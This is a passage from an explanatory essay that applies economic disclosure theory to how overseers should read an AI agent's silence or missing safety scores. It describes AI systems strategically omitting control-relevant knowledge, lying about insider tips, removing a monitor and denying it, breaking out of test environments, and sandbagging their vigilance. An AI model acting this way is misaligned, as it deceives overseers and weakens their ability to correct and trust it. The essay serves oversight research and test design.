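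The overseer may gain nothing by announcing in advance how she will treat warnings and silence. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) found that, under natural conditions on the evidence, a decision-maker who commits to a reward policy beforehand gets the same result as one who decides after seeing the evidence.

It is easy to see why a promise wouldn't help in the simple warning game. A reviewer with a dangerous change can choose between the treatment she promises for a proven hazard and the treatment she promises for an empty box. A reviewer with a harmless change can only get the treatment for an empty box. Whatever she promises, dangerous changes will fare at least as well as harmless ones, and the best she can do is treat them alike. (Rewarding the reviewer for the warnings themselves is another matter, because it changes what the reviewer wants.)

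A second reviewer with the opposite aim could help her much more. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied decision-makers who hear from several informed parties. They found that if the decision-maker knows the parties' preferences conflict, the parties need to be able to prove surprisingly little for the decision-maker to infer the truth.

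Suppose a second AI gains whenever the engineer blocks a change. If it finds a hole in the refund code, it will post the attack, whatever the first reviewer would prefer. If it posts nothing, she can conclude that the change is safe without anyone having to prove it. This is unraveling with the roles reversed. Silence still reveals the worst case for the sender, which is now a harmless change. But the engineer has to be sure that the second AI would have found the hole and that it gains by exposing it.

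## Where the argument breaks down

An overseer can conclude the worst from a missing safety score only if all six conditions of the argument hold. Economists have modeled how much one can still infer when four of them fail.

To keep the algebra short, let the safety score run from 0 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5, with every value equally likely. The engineer's initial estimate is then 0.5. If all the conditions hold, a missing score lowers it to 0.

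### The agent may have nothing to show

Suppose the test copy of the shop sometimes crashes and leaves the agent without a score. The agent can't prove that the crash happened, so the engineer can't tell a crash from a score the agent withheld. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied senders in this position. *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) restates the result that there is exactly one threshold above which an informed sender discloses. This threshold is below average quality and falls as the sender becomes more likely to have the information.

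Let q be the probability that the agent has a score, and let t be the engineer's estimate when no score is attached. The agent attaches a score above t, because the engineer would otherwise underrate the change, and leaves off a score below t.

A missing score therefore has two possible sources. With probability 1 − q the tests crashed, and those changes average 0.5. With probability qt the agent had a score below t, and those changes average t/2. The engineer's estimate has to be the average of both groups, weighted by their size:

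t = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − q, the positive solution is t = s/(1 + s).

| Chance that the agent has a score (q) | Engineer's estimate if none is attached (t) | Chance that the agent had a score and hid it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

The more capable the engineer knows the agent to be, the more its silence counts against it. If the supplier fixes the tests so that they crash one time in 100 instead of one time in two, a missing score suggests a much worse result, though the agent is no less honest than before. But even at the lower crash rate, the agent can still withhold the worst 9% of scores, because the engineer can't rule out a crash. To halve that share, the company would have to cut the crash rate again, to about a quarter of its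 new level.

This is consistent with the earlier result that silence from a better detector is more reassuring, because that result concerned missing warnings. A safety score can be good news, so the more often the agent has one, the worse it looks when the agent doesn't report one.

The q in the formula is also the chance that the agent has the evidence for this particular change. If a model has no access to the test copy, q is zero however capable the model is, so the engineer should stay at 0.5. If she can see from the test system's own log that the attacks ran, q is 1 for that change and she can go back to assuming the worst.

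The example so far assumes that crashes are unrelated to the quality of the code. In practice, tangled code may crash the tests more often and also contain more holes. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) describes a model by Peris (2024) in which the chance of having information depends on its content. Suppose the tests crash half the time, and the changes that crash them would have scored only 0.25 on average. The engineer's estimate after a missing score is then 0.22 instead of 0.41. Her worry about the code would be justified, but she would be wrong to accuse the agent, because it hid a score in fewer than one in five of these cases.

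An engineer often has a second source, and the agent's silence affects how much she should trust it. Libgober and colleagues study investors who hear outside news about a company, which may be true or noise, while its manager stays silent. In the online shop, the outside news could come from an automatic scanner that gives the true score half the time and a random number otherwise. The agent has a score 90% of the time and sees the scanner's score before deciding whether to attach its own.

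If the scanner rates the change at 0.8 and the agent attaches nothing, the chance that the scanner is right falls from 50% to 19%, because an agent that knew the score was 0.8 would have shown it. Libgober and colleagues similarly write that investors take the favourable news "with a grain of salt". If the scanner rates the change at 0.1, the agent's silence raises the chance that the scanner is right to 82%.

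### Reporting may cost the agent something

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) assumed that the sender always has the information but loses something by disclosing it. A company might have to hire an auditor, for instance, or might give away secrets to its competitors.

Suppose attaching a score lowers the agent's payoff by c, in the same units as the engineer's estimate. An agent at the threshold t ends up with t − c if it attaches the score. If it doesn't, the engineer assumes the average of the scores below the threshold, so the agent ends up with t/2. The agent is indifferent at the threshold, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

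When the cost of attaching a score is 0.1, the agent withholds every score below 0.2, and the engineer's estimate after silence is 0.1. An agent with a score of 0.19 stays silent and lets her underrate the change, because correcting her would raise her estimate by only 0.09, which is less than the cost. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no agent attaches a score, so a missing score carries no information.

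Whatever discourages an AI agent from reporting has to come from its training or instructions, since it has no auditor to pay. If training rewarded the agent for finishing jobs, it may leave out a poor score that would halt the release and make it fail the task. It may also not report because writing up results takes time and computation it could spend on the job, or because the company told it not to send messages while it works.

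A ban on messages differs from a fee because it stops the agent from reporting any score, however good. Bertomeu and colleagues show that Dye's model is a special case of a cost model, in which the cost is either zero or infinite and only the sender knows which. An agent that is banned from posting in half its jobs is therefore like an agent whose tests crash half the time, and the engineer's estimate after silence is again 0.41. If she knows which jobs the ban covers, she shouldn't infer anything from a missing score in those jobs.

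The two problems can occur together, and *Random Disclosure Costs* gives an equation that combines them. With a 10% chance of a crash and a cost of 0.1, the agent withholds scores below 0.35. The crashes alone would give a threshold of 0.24, and the cost alone 0.20.

How much an agent withholds also depends on how the disclosure cost varies with its score. In the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, where the worst possible value is zero, full disclosure is possible if and only if the cost never exceeds the value of what the agent would disclose. A flat cost of 0.05 exceeds the lowest scores, and the agent withholds every score below 0.1. If the cost is instead a tenth of the score, it still averages 0.05 but never exceeds the score, and the agent withholds nothing.

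An AI agent, by contrast, probably faces worse consequences for reporting a low score than a high one. A score of 0.9 goes through without comment, while a score of 0.1 brings questions, more tests and perhaps the end of the job. The agent therefore has the most to lose by reporting the scores that the engineer most needs to see.

A reviewer that wants exactly what the shop wants can also stay silent because of the cost of commenting. Suppose the company has told the reviewer to keep its comments few, and it behaves as if each comment cost the shop $500. With $10,000 at stake, it comments only when it puts the probability of a hazard above 5%. The engineer can read a change for $200, so she would like to read any change where that probability is above 2%. Changes between 2% and 5% reach her with no comment, even though nobody has hidden anything for a bad reason. If she knows the reviewer's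 threshold, she can still rely on its silence to rule out risks above 5%.

An overseer usually won't know how much an agent stands to lose by disclosing bad news, and economists have the same difficulty with companies. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to earnings forecasts issued by company managers and estimated that the costs of disclosure were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which can't happen in the classic models without random costs. So an overseer who sees an agent sometimes volunteer a poor score should be slow to conclude that it always would.

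Raising the cost of disclosure doesn't necessarily produce more silence either. A second paper, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), models a receiver who may misread what the sender discloses. An engineer who skims, for example, might read a score of 0.15 as 0.3. A mediocre agent then gains from showing its score, because she may mistake it for a better agent, whereas she would place it among the worst if it stayed silent. In this model, every agent may still disclose when the cost is small. When the cost is too high for full disclosure, there are two possible equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, raising the cost further increases disclosure.

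That result depends on which equilibrium people settle into, so it is no reason to make reporting harder. But it fits the accounting research, where measures of disclosure costs don't consistently predict how often companies disclose. An overseer who learns that reporting has become harder for an agent shouldn't be too sure how much more the agent will leave out.

### The agent may want something else

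In all these calculations, the agent wants the engineer's estimate to be as high as possible. She reads a missing score as a low one because she knows which scores the agent would want to hide. If she is wrong about that, she may draw the opposite of the right conclusion.

A missing score suggests a bad change if the agent wants its work to go live, because such an agent hides low scores. If the agent instead wants the work stopped, it hides high scores, and the overseer should assume that a change with no score is excellent. A company could easily produce an agent like this by rewarding its reviewer for every change it blocks.

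A missing score is harder to interpret when the agent wants approval, because the scores it hides depend on what the engineer has written. To please her, it would leave out a low score if she had written that the refund change must go live by Friday, but a high one if she had written that this programmer's code is always broken. She would have to work out which result she had seemed to hope for before she could interpret the missing score.

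Some agents may have no stable aim, and favour release in one job and caution in the next because of small differences in their instructions. Suppose the engineer thinks the agent is equally likely to favour releasing the change or blocking it. Her estimate then stays at 0.5 after a missing score, because the agent could be hiding a high score or a low one and she has no reason to suspect one more than the other.

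Even a small doubt about the agent's motive matters. Let w be the probability that the agent wants the change released, with 1 − w the probability that it wants it blocked. It always has a score and pays nothing to attach it. If t is again the estimate after silence, the first kind of agent hides scores below t and the second hides scores above t. Averaging over both gives

t = 1 / (1 + √(w/(1 − w)))

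If the overseer is 90% sure that the agent wants the change released, a missing score lowers her estimate to 0.25. A 10% chance that the agent had no score lowered it to 0.24. Slight doubt about what an agent wants therefore weakens the inference about as much as slight doubt about what it knows.

Seidmann and Winter (1997) extended the original argument to some senders whose preferred outcome depends on what they know. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) showed that if every vague message has a "worst case", a receiver who assumes it can ensure that nobody gains by being vague. Of the kinds of sender who could have sent the message, the worst case is one that none of the others would want to be mistaken for.

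If the agent always wants release, the worst case is a score of 0, but if it may want either outcome, there may be no worst case. For example, one agent may have a score of 0.2 and want release, while another has a score of 0.8 and wants the change blocked. Each would like the engineer to mistake it for the other, so whichever one she assumes she is dealing with, the other gains by staying silent.

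*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers a buyer who could prove how much an item is worth to her. She gains nothing by doing so, because the seller would then charge her the full amount. The paper finds that in a broad class of such games, the possible outcomes range from full disclosure through partial disclosure to none. A receiver in one of these games needs to know which outcome the players have settled into to interpret silence, because the rules alone don't determine what it means.

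Knowing what kind of agent one is overseeing may be the hardest condition to meet for AI systems. Even OpenAI could not yet explain its agents' behaviour in the October incidents. If the agents were overzealous in following instructions, what they leave out of their reports depends on how those instructions are worded. If they tend to evade monitoring, a gap in their reports suggests that they had something to hide. An engineer with less access than OpenAI can hardly be 90% sure which kind of agent she has.

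### The overseer may trust silence too much

The remaining condition concerns the person interpreting the silence. Jin and colleagues tested it with their game of showing or hiding a number from 1 to 5. In it, 324 people each played 45 rounds in changing anonymous pairs. Some learned the true number after every round, while others got no feedback.

Senders disclosed the 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and the 3s more than 80%, but the 2s only 44.5% and the 1s 11%. In theory, they should have disclosed every 2.

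| Treatment | Average guess after silence | Actual average of undisclosed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 |

Someone who drew no inference from silence would have guessed 3, and without feedback the receivers went about 60% of the way from there to the true average. Someone who followed the theory strictly and guessed 1 every time would have been further from the true average than the receivers were. Because real senders hide some 2s and 3s, receivers should have been less suspicious than the theory implies, though more suspicious than most of them were.

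The senders understood this better than the receivers. On average they predicted receivers' guesses accurately, and they mostly acted on those predictions. In the sessions with fixed roles and no feedback, a sender who showed a 2 got an average guess of 2.20, and one who stayed silent got 2.24, so senders had no reason to show it. With feedback, showing a 2 was better, with an average guess of 2.16 against 1.90 for silence. This is worrying for AI systems that learn from people's approval. If those people are lenient about missing information, training may reward an agent for leaving it out, even if nobody intended that.

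The receivers' mistake fits cursed equilibrium, a model that Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed and *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) explains. A "cursed" player correctly predicts how often other people take each action but ignores the connection between their actions and what they know. In the number game, such a receiver would know that about a third of senders stay silent and that all five numbers are equally likely, and still guess 3. Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each of their receivers was and found that most were either almost fully naive or hardly naive at all. A company with several engineers may therefore have some who interpret a missing score well and others who hardly notice it.

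When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one further decision, the receivers' mistakes were about as large as before. Evidence on whether general information helps is mixed. In an earlier summary for VoxEU, the researchers reported that receivers guessed better when told how often senders had disclosed each number, but in the later experiment with 324 people, the same kind of information made no significant difference.

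Receivers guessed more accurately when they got prompt feedback on each decision. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, their average guess after silence was 1.50, close to the true average of 1.46. Without feedback, they were still guessing about 0.4 to 0.6 too high at the end.

The engineer's situation is closer to that of the group without feedback. If she approves a change with no score and it is harmless, nothing happens. If it contains a hole, she may never find out, or she may find out months later, when she may not remember that the score was missing. The agent may also have changed by then. If a company replaces its model every few months, its engineers are repeatedly in the position of players in the early rounds of the game, when people make the largest mistakes.

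### Films and restaurants

Outside the laboratory, film studios sometimes release a film without letting critics see it first. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), whose work Jin and colleagues summarise, found that studios do this with their weaker films. Their data suggest that audiences don't fully work out that a film without reviews tends to be worse. This is close to the engineer's problem, since a filmgoer who knows that reviews normally appear before release can notice when they are missing.

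Restaurant hygiene grades are a less clear case. Where posting the grade was voluntary, many restaurants didn't post it. This may be because customers don't infer a bad grade from a missing one, but there are other possible explanations. For example, some customers may not know that grades exist, so they can't notice a missing one.

A very good restaurant may also leave its grade off because its reputation is enough, which economists call countersignalling. Bederson and colleagues (2018), which Jin and colleagues cite on incomplete disclosure, reported evidence of this. The equivalent in the online shop would be a trusted agent that attaches scores only to its doubtful changes. An engineer who assumed the worst whenever a score was missing would then delay the agent's best work. So the restaurant evidence shows that disclosure is often incomplete in practice, but it supports the claim that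 people misread silence less strongly than the film evidence does.

### Language models as receivers

The overseer might itself be an AI system, such as a model that approves other agents' changes in place of the engineer. It is largely an open question whether such a model would interpret a missing score any better than a person would.

The most direct evidence comes from *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), in which five language models played a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, say, a used car, and takes a small penalty for each one it states. The receiver can check a few of the claims, also at a penalty, and then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out. The researchers measured the receiver's "pessimism", meaning how far its estimates of the omitted facts fell below their average value before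 any message, weighted by importance.

In the smaller game, pessimism ranged from 0.03 to 0.10. In the larger game, it was between −0.02 and 0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-4.1 mini. These three models therefore assumed roughly average values for the facts that senders left out, even though those facts made up half or more of the total importance.

That looks like the cursed receiver who guesses 3, but the game doesn't show how much pessimism would have been right. Senders had to pay for each claim, so they had an innocent reason to leave facts out. On some facts they also did better if the receiver's estimate was accurate, so they had nothing to gain by hiding a low value. Mahmud and colleagues do report that receivers became more pessimistic and sceptical in response to a sender that left out a great deal. The five models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do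 better.

Auctions test a similar inference. When several bidders compete for something that is worth the same to all of them, the winner is often the one who most overestimated its value. A careful bidder allows for this by considering what winning would imply about the other bidders' estimates, much as a careful overseer considers what an AI's silence implies about what it knows. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that language models failed to make this allowance in sealed-bid auctions where the winner paid its own bid. The winner lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

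Models seem to do better when the evidence is in front of them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, gave models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Without special instructions, the large models' beliefs about guilt correlated moderately with those given by Bayes' rule, and the small models' beliefs correlated less. But the models eventually saw all the evidence in each case, so they never had to infer what a prosecutor had left out. Competence at persuasion games also varies a lot between models. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in 62 settings where theory gives a clear answer, and only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched the theory well enough for the researchers to use them.

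A company could test a model with the number game before letting it approve other agents' work. The model would play the receiver against senders whose habits the company knows, including some with no number to show and some that want a low guess. Its guesses after silence should change with the kind of sender. If they stay near 3, the model is treating a missing number as uninformative, and it would probably treat a missing safety score the same way.

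## Leaving out what matters most

So far the engineer has used one reporting rate for every hazard her reviewer notices. But a reviewer may report nearly all the small problems and leave out the large ones. Choosing which findings to report according to their content is called selective reporting.

Suppose 80% of changes contain no hazard, 15% contain a minor one, such as a wrong date in the refund email, and 5% contain a severe one, such as a bug that lets strangers claim refunds. The reviewer reports 90% of the minor hazards and none of the severe ones, and it raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 changes, 865 get no warning.

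| Type of change | Number | Number with no warning | Share of all changes with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 800 | 800 | 92.5% |
| Minor hazard | 150 | 15 | 1.7% |
| Severe hazard | 50 | 50 | 5.8% |

When the reviewer raises no warning, the chance of any hazard falls from 20% to 7.5%, but the chance of a severe one rises from 5% to 5.8%. An engineer who assumes that the reviewer reports 90% of all hazards would put the chance of a severe one at 0.6%, less than a ninth of the true figure. Reading a change is worth her time once that chance reaches 2%, so she reads none of the changes that get no comment, when she should read them all.

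The mistake is easy to make because the reviewer caught 135 of the 150 minor hazards, and most of the hazards the overseer sees are minor. Even if she later learned about all 200 hazards, she could still go wrong by pooling them. The pooled flag rate is 67.5%, which would put the chance of a severe hazard after silence at 1.9%, just under that threshold.

The overseer needs a separate reporting rate for severe hazards, and a few cases can be enough to show that it is low. A reviewer that reported 90% of severe hazards would have only a 1% chance of leaving out two in a row, if the two omissions were independent. But finding two such omissions is hard, because the reviewer won't point them out.

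Even without a bad motive, the reviewer will leave the same comment boxes empty if severe holes are harder to spot, and the percentages will be the same.

### Ten checks and three good results

Selective reporting also makes a search record harder to trust, to a degree that depends on what the overseer knows about the number of checks. Suppose the agent that wrote the refund change can run ten standard security checks, and it attaches records of three that the code passed. As before, it can leave out a record but can't forge one, and its goal is for the change to go live. The engineer knows from past changes that code passes each check 80% of the time, independently of the others.

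If she knows that all ten checks ran, she should conclude that the code failed the seven missing ones. If she doesn't know how many ran, she should expect fewer failures. The table shows how many of the seven she should expect the code to fail, including any that weren't run but that it would fail.

| What the engineer knows | Expected failures among the seven |
|---|---|
| All ten checks ran | 7 |
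| Each check had a 90% chance of running | 5 |
| Each check had a 50% chance of running | 2.3 |
| Only the three she can see ran | 1.4 |

The same three records could come from fairly sound code or from code with seven holes. To tell which, the engineer only needs the number of checks that ran, which she could get from the test machine's log without seeing any results.

The problem gets worse if the agent can repeat a check. Suppose the code passes an unreliable check one time in ten. The agent needs thirty runs on average to collect three passes, and the records of those passes look the same as records from code that passed on its first three runs.

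*Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin, 2003) studies financial markets using the model of selective evidence that Jiang describes. It predicts that returns vary more after a poor disclosed outcome than after a good one. The example of the ten checks suggests why. If each check had an even chance of running and the agent shows eight passes, two results are in doubt. If it shows three passes, seven are in doubt, and the standard deviation of the number of failures is nearly twice as large.

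When an agent either had one exact safety score or had none, the engineer could trust any score it showed her. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), investors in such models are sceptical only about silence, and they doubt the disclosures themselves only when the manager doesn't know the value perfectly. With the ten checks, the engineer has to doubt favourable results as well as silence, because their meaning depends on what the agent left out.

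### When importance is the reason

A reviewer that misses severe hazards because they are subtle would report them if it noticed them. In strategic omission, the reviewer stays silent about a hazard it has noticed because of how the overseer would likely respond. A safety researcher developed this idea in mid-2024 while at OpenAI and published the analysis after leaving.

The analysis concerns knowledge that would significantly affect whether people stay in control of AI systems. Examples include severe security holes in an AI company's servers, workable strategies for a model to gain power, and how far a model's aims differ from the intended ones. The refund hole is bad for the shop but doesn't qualify. A hole in the shop's approval system that let AI agents approve their own changes would come closer.

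Such knowledge has four properties:

- It is easy to deny. The model doesn't have to construct a story, because "not to my knowledge" is enough.
- It is salient. The model can tell when somebody is asking about it, so an indirect question is unlikely to slip past.
- It is easy to verify once told. An engineer who hears about the hole in the approval system can try it.
- It is otherwise secret. People are unlikely to find it unless an advanced model tells them.

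One honest answer from the model would settle the matter for an overseer, but unless the model raises it, she has no way to learn that there is anything to ask about. She therefore can't treat the model's silence as an admission.

A model's omission is strategic if the model would have answered had it not believed the knowledge was important for control. A model that doesn't report the hole in the approval system, but readily reports an equally subtle one in the gift-card page, behaves as this definition predicts. If it reports neither, it probably has some other problem.

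A model can leave out what matters most only if several things are true. It must have the knowledge, which the researcher thought unlikely of models in 2024. That judgement now looks outdated, because OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026, so some models can evidently find holes in the systems meant to contain them. The model must also understand its situation, including that people are trying to use it, that a given question is meant to draw out this knowledge, and what would follow if it answered. Finally, it needs a goal that an honest answer would harm, and that goal must persist across many ways of asking. These traits need only appear whenever somebody asks the important question.

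A model would probably struggle to keep withholding important information. One copy of a model doesn't know what people have asked the other copies, so their answers may conflict. Techniques that get models to use their full abilities often work regardless of why a model is holding back. Better oversight methods may also help people catch false denials.

Each of these reasons has a weakness. Techniques for drawing out abilities mostly improve average performance, but strategic omission affects only a few chosen cases. A false "I don't know" is also unusually hard to disprove, because the only clear way to do it is to get the model to produce the knowledge somewhere else.

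The researcher now considers this kind of analysis much less useful than it once seemed, but still lists strategic omission among the main things to look for when testing models for misaligned behaviour. Both positions seem sensible, because an overseer can use the conditions above to help design a test for strategic omission, but not to estimate how likely it is.

### Lies, refusals, inability and brevity

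An agent can conceal a fact by omission while saying only true things, but this is hard to keep up under questioning without lying. In an example from *When Agents Collude* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B plays a trader who acts on an inside tip about a merger. In its private reasoning, it plans to leave the tip out, and its report to the manager then gives public market data and market sentiment as the basis for the trade. When the manager asks about prior knowledge, the model answers that its decisions were "based solely on the publicly available market data". The paper classes the whole exchange as concealment by omission. That fits the first report, but "solely" makes the later answer a lie. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor on October 6 also left the fact out first and then denied it.

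A refusal at least shows that there is a gap. If the reviewer declines to discuss the approval system, the engineer can ask someone else to look at it. But a refusal can be mistaken for a warning. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other was impossible because the researchers had changed a single value or assumption. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten of the impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the solvable ones, and the only reason it gave each time was the difficulty of calculating by hand. Its ten correct rejections therefore don't show whether it noticed the flaws.

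Inability is harder to separate from omission, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong answer into an earlier step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the corrupted problems from the clean ones. Given one of each, the probe picked out the corrupted one more than 98% of the time. But when asked how confident they were, the models gave only two values, and their error rate was about the same at both.

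Nobody had given these models a reason to hide anything. Their activations contained some trace of the error, but that doesn't show that the models could have reported it. An overseer who treated every mismatch between a model's activations and its reports as concealment would wrongly accuse many models.

Every report leaves something out, so concealment can be hard to tell from ordinary brevity. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested nine models on everyday computer tasks under pressures such as a conflicting order or a broken file. They counted an omission as concealment only if the agent already knew the fact, the fact was material, and the report implied completeness or otherwise called for it. In one task, the user wanted to send a resignation letter, but the PDF was empty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote replacement content, attached the modified file, and didn't mention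 this in its final report. Even in a one-line report, most people would want to be told that the agent had written their letter.

Among the 414 deceptive runs that Zhang and colleagues could classify, 69 involved concealment and 343 involved false claims. The count for concealment may be too low, because to identify it the judge has to establish what the agent knew before writing its report. The judge was a language model, and models are poor at this sort of task. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest kind of error for six models to detect in a chain of reasoning. When prompted to look for omissions, the models caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

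Tests of omission are also scarce. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception and related failures. All 50 tested for false content, but only 18% tested for omission. They say omission is tested less often because the test has to specify what the model should have said.

Zhang and colleagues judged what the agents reported without considering why they reported it, so the 69 concealments are not a count of strategic omissions either. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) does require a motive, defining deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Even this definition doesn't quite cover strategic omission, since an engineer who has never thought about the approval system has no false belief about it.

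### A definition based on payoffs

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define withholding formally. Let o be what an agent privately observes, T(o) a truthful report that preserves everything relevant to the task, and m the message it actually sends. Write σ(m) for the information in a message. The agent withholds if

σ(m) ⊊ σ(T(o))

An incomplete report leaves out some or all of the information in the truthful report. A false report is a message that a truthful agent would never send. Either one is strategic if it raises the agent's expected payoff while the system as a whole does no better than it would under truthful reporting.

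The payoff definition depends on who gains from the silence, while the counterfactual test depends on the reason for it, so they can classify the same omission differently. Suppose training has penalised the reviewer for long comments, and it leaves out a severe hole because explaining it would take a page. The reviewer gains and the shop loses, so the omission is strategic under the payoff definition. It fails the counterfactual test, because the reviewer would also have left out a trivial problem that took a page to explain. Conversely, a model might hide a hole to protect some goal but be mistaken that hiding it helps, in which case the omission passes the counterfactual test but isn't strategic under the payoff definition.

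An overseer can use the payoff definition if she knows what the agent gains from each outcome. She can use the counterfactual definition without knowing this, but she has to run an experiment.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth between −1 and 2 points. The first drone sees every value and passes on the targets to the second, which can't check them. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Across eight runs, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports (56%) gave a false value, and the rate was at least 37.5% in every run.

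In one round, the first drone reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the cell worth 1, and the first took the cell worth 2. These were the two best cells available, so the team lost nothing and the first drone got the larger share.

The 72 reports contain false values, so they measure misreporting and don't show how often players stayed silent. They do show that reports can be heavily distorted even when the selfish incentive is weak, if nobody can check them. Running the same game without individual scores would help show how many of the false values were mistakes.

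### Asking the same question at different stakes

The most direct way to show strategic omission is to run the counterfactual test as an experiment, in which the overseer asks matched questions that differ only in how important the model thinks the answer is.

In the online shop, the engineer could plant the same hole in many copies of the approval system. Half the copies come with a note that the shop will retire the system tonight, and half with a note that it will control all AI agents for the next year. The code is identical, so the hole is equally hard to find. A helpful reviewer has more reason to report the hole in the system that will stay in use. If it reports the hole more often in the system about to be retired, few innocent explanations remain.

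She would need a fair number of trials. If the reviewer reports 45 of 50 holes in the retiring system and 30 of 50 in the other, the gap is nearly four times its standard error. If it reports 9 of 10 and 6 of 10, the gap could easily be luck.

Shi and colleagues call comparisons of this kind incentive-sensitive evaluation. They argue that nobody can tell from a misleading output alone whether a model chose it to serve a goal or produced it out of a habit learned in training. Existing benchmarks run similar tests but vary something else. Yang and Wang's pairs differ in whether a flaw exists, and Zhang and colleagues pair each task with a version without pressure.

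A clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model that recognises the experiment could report every flaw in it and still not report one in real work.

An easier method is to ask many copies of the same model. Suppose each copy leaves out the hole 95% of the time, independently of the others. With sixty copies, there is a 95% chance that at least one mentions it, and one is enough because the engineer can check. But copies share the same training, so they may all stay silent for the same reason, in which case asking more of them adds very little. If one copy does disclose the hole, that proves the hole exists and the model can find it, but the other 59 may have either missed it or found it and left it out.

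### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't mention

Researchers can also measure what a model recognises separately from what it mentions. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using models trained to write summaries, judge whether a summary contained a flaw, and describe the flaw.

In one experiment, a model produced two answers, and two methods were used to pick the better one. The first used the model's own judgement of which answer was more likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, and people rated how serious each valid criticism was. If the first method picks better answers, the model can recognise more flaws than it puts into words.

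The model's judgements were better than its criticisms on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but worse on six-digit addition and a reading test. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same size as models improved, and the researchers found no consistent trend across the other tasks. They concluded that large models may have relevant knowledge they "cannot or do not articulate". As they point out, a model might correctly judge that a summary is flawed because the writing style suggests a careless writer, yet be unable to report a mistake because it doesn't know of any particular one.

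Later tests don't always distinguish detecting a flaw from reporting it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), for example, credits a model with criticising a faulty question only if its output identifies and explains the flaw. A model that detected the flaw but didn't mention it would get the same score as one that never detected it.

Yang and Wang's study does separate them, and it found a third possibility. Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received. The model described the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 it then answered a corrected version of the problem and still marked the original as "solved". Six of those 11 replies mentioned the correction in a field for reasons, and the other five mentioned it only in the surrounding text.

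A person who read the whole reply would have been warned, but an automatic system that read only the status would have received "solved" every time, so an overseer relying on that system would have had no warning. The choice of labels partly caused this. When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to name and explain the defect, three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three of the four also solved fewer of the valid ones.

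An older model, Sonnet 5, failed in another way. On 14 of the 30 impossible problems it carried out a check that should have exposed the flaw and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. A log would show that Sonnet 5 had the evidence in front of it, and an overseer might wrongly infer that it knew. (AI raters sorted the failures into these types, and nobody has checked their labels against human ones.)

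For models that write out their reasoning, *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) uses one checklist for the visible answer and another for the reasoning. If a hazard appears only in the reasoning, the model considered it and left it out of the answer. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper also reports far fewer risky behaviours in newer generations of models, and suggests that those models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them.

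These studies measure the gap between what a model recognises and what it reports, but they don't vary the stakes, so they can't show that importance causes the gap. The engineer could vary the stakes herself. Suppose the reviewer answers correctly nine times in ten when she asks whether a change is dangerous, for both minor and severe hazards. When it writes comments without being asked about danger, it mentions eight in ten of the minor hazards and two in ten of the severe ones. Poor detection wouldn't account for that difference, so she would next check whether the severe hazards are harder to explain.

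## Not looking as a way to have nothing to report

An AI reviewer that knows about a hole in the refund code and keeps quiet can be caught. Its log may contain a successful attack, or another copy of the same model may mention the hole. A reviewer that never looks hard enough to find the hole avoids both risks, and if the engineer asks whether it found any problems, it can truthfully say no.

Sandbagged vigilance means looking less carefully than one could, so that there is less to report. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and most research on it concerns models that hold back when people test what they can do. A reviewer could also hold back while keeping watch, for example by skimming the payment file or running only the two quickest of its ten checks. A reviewer that skims never acquires the information that a concealing reviewer would withhold, so an honesty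 test that compares a model's statements with its beliefs will find nothing wrong.

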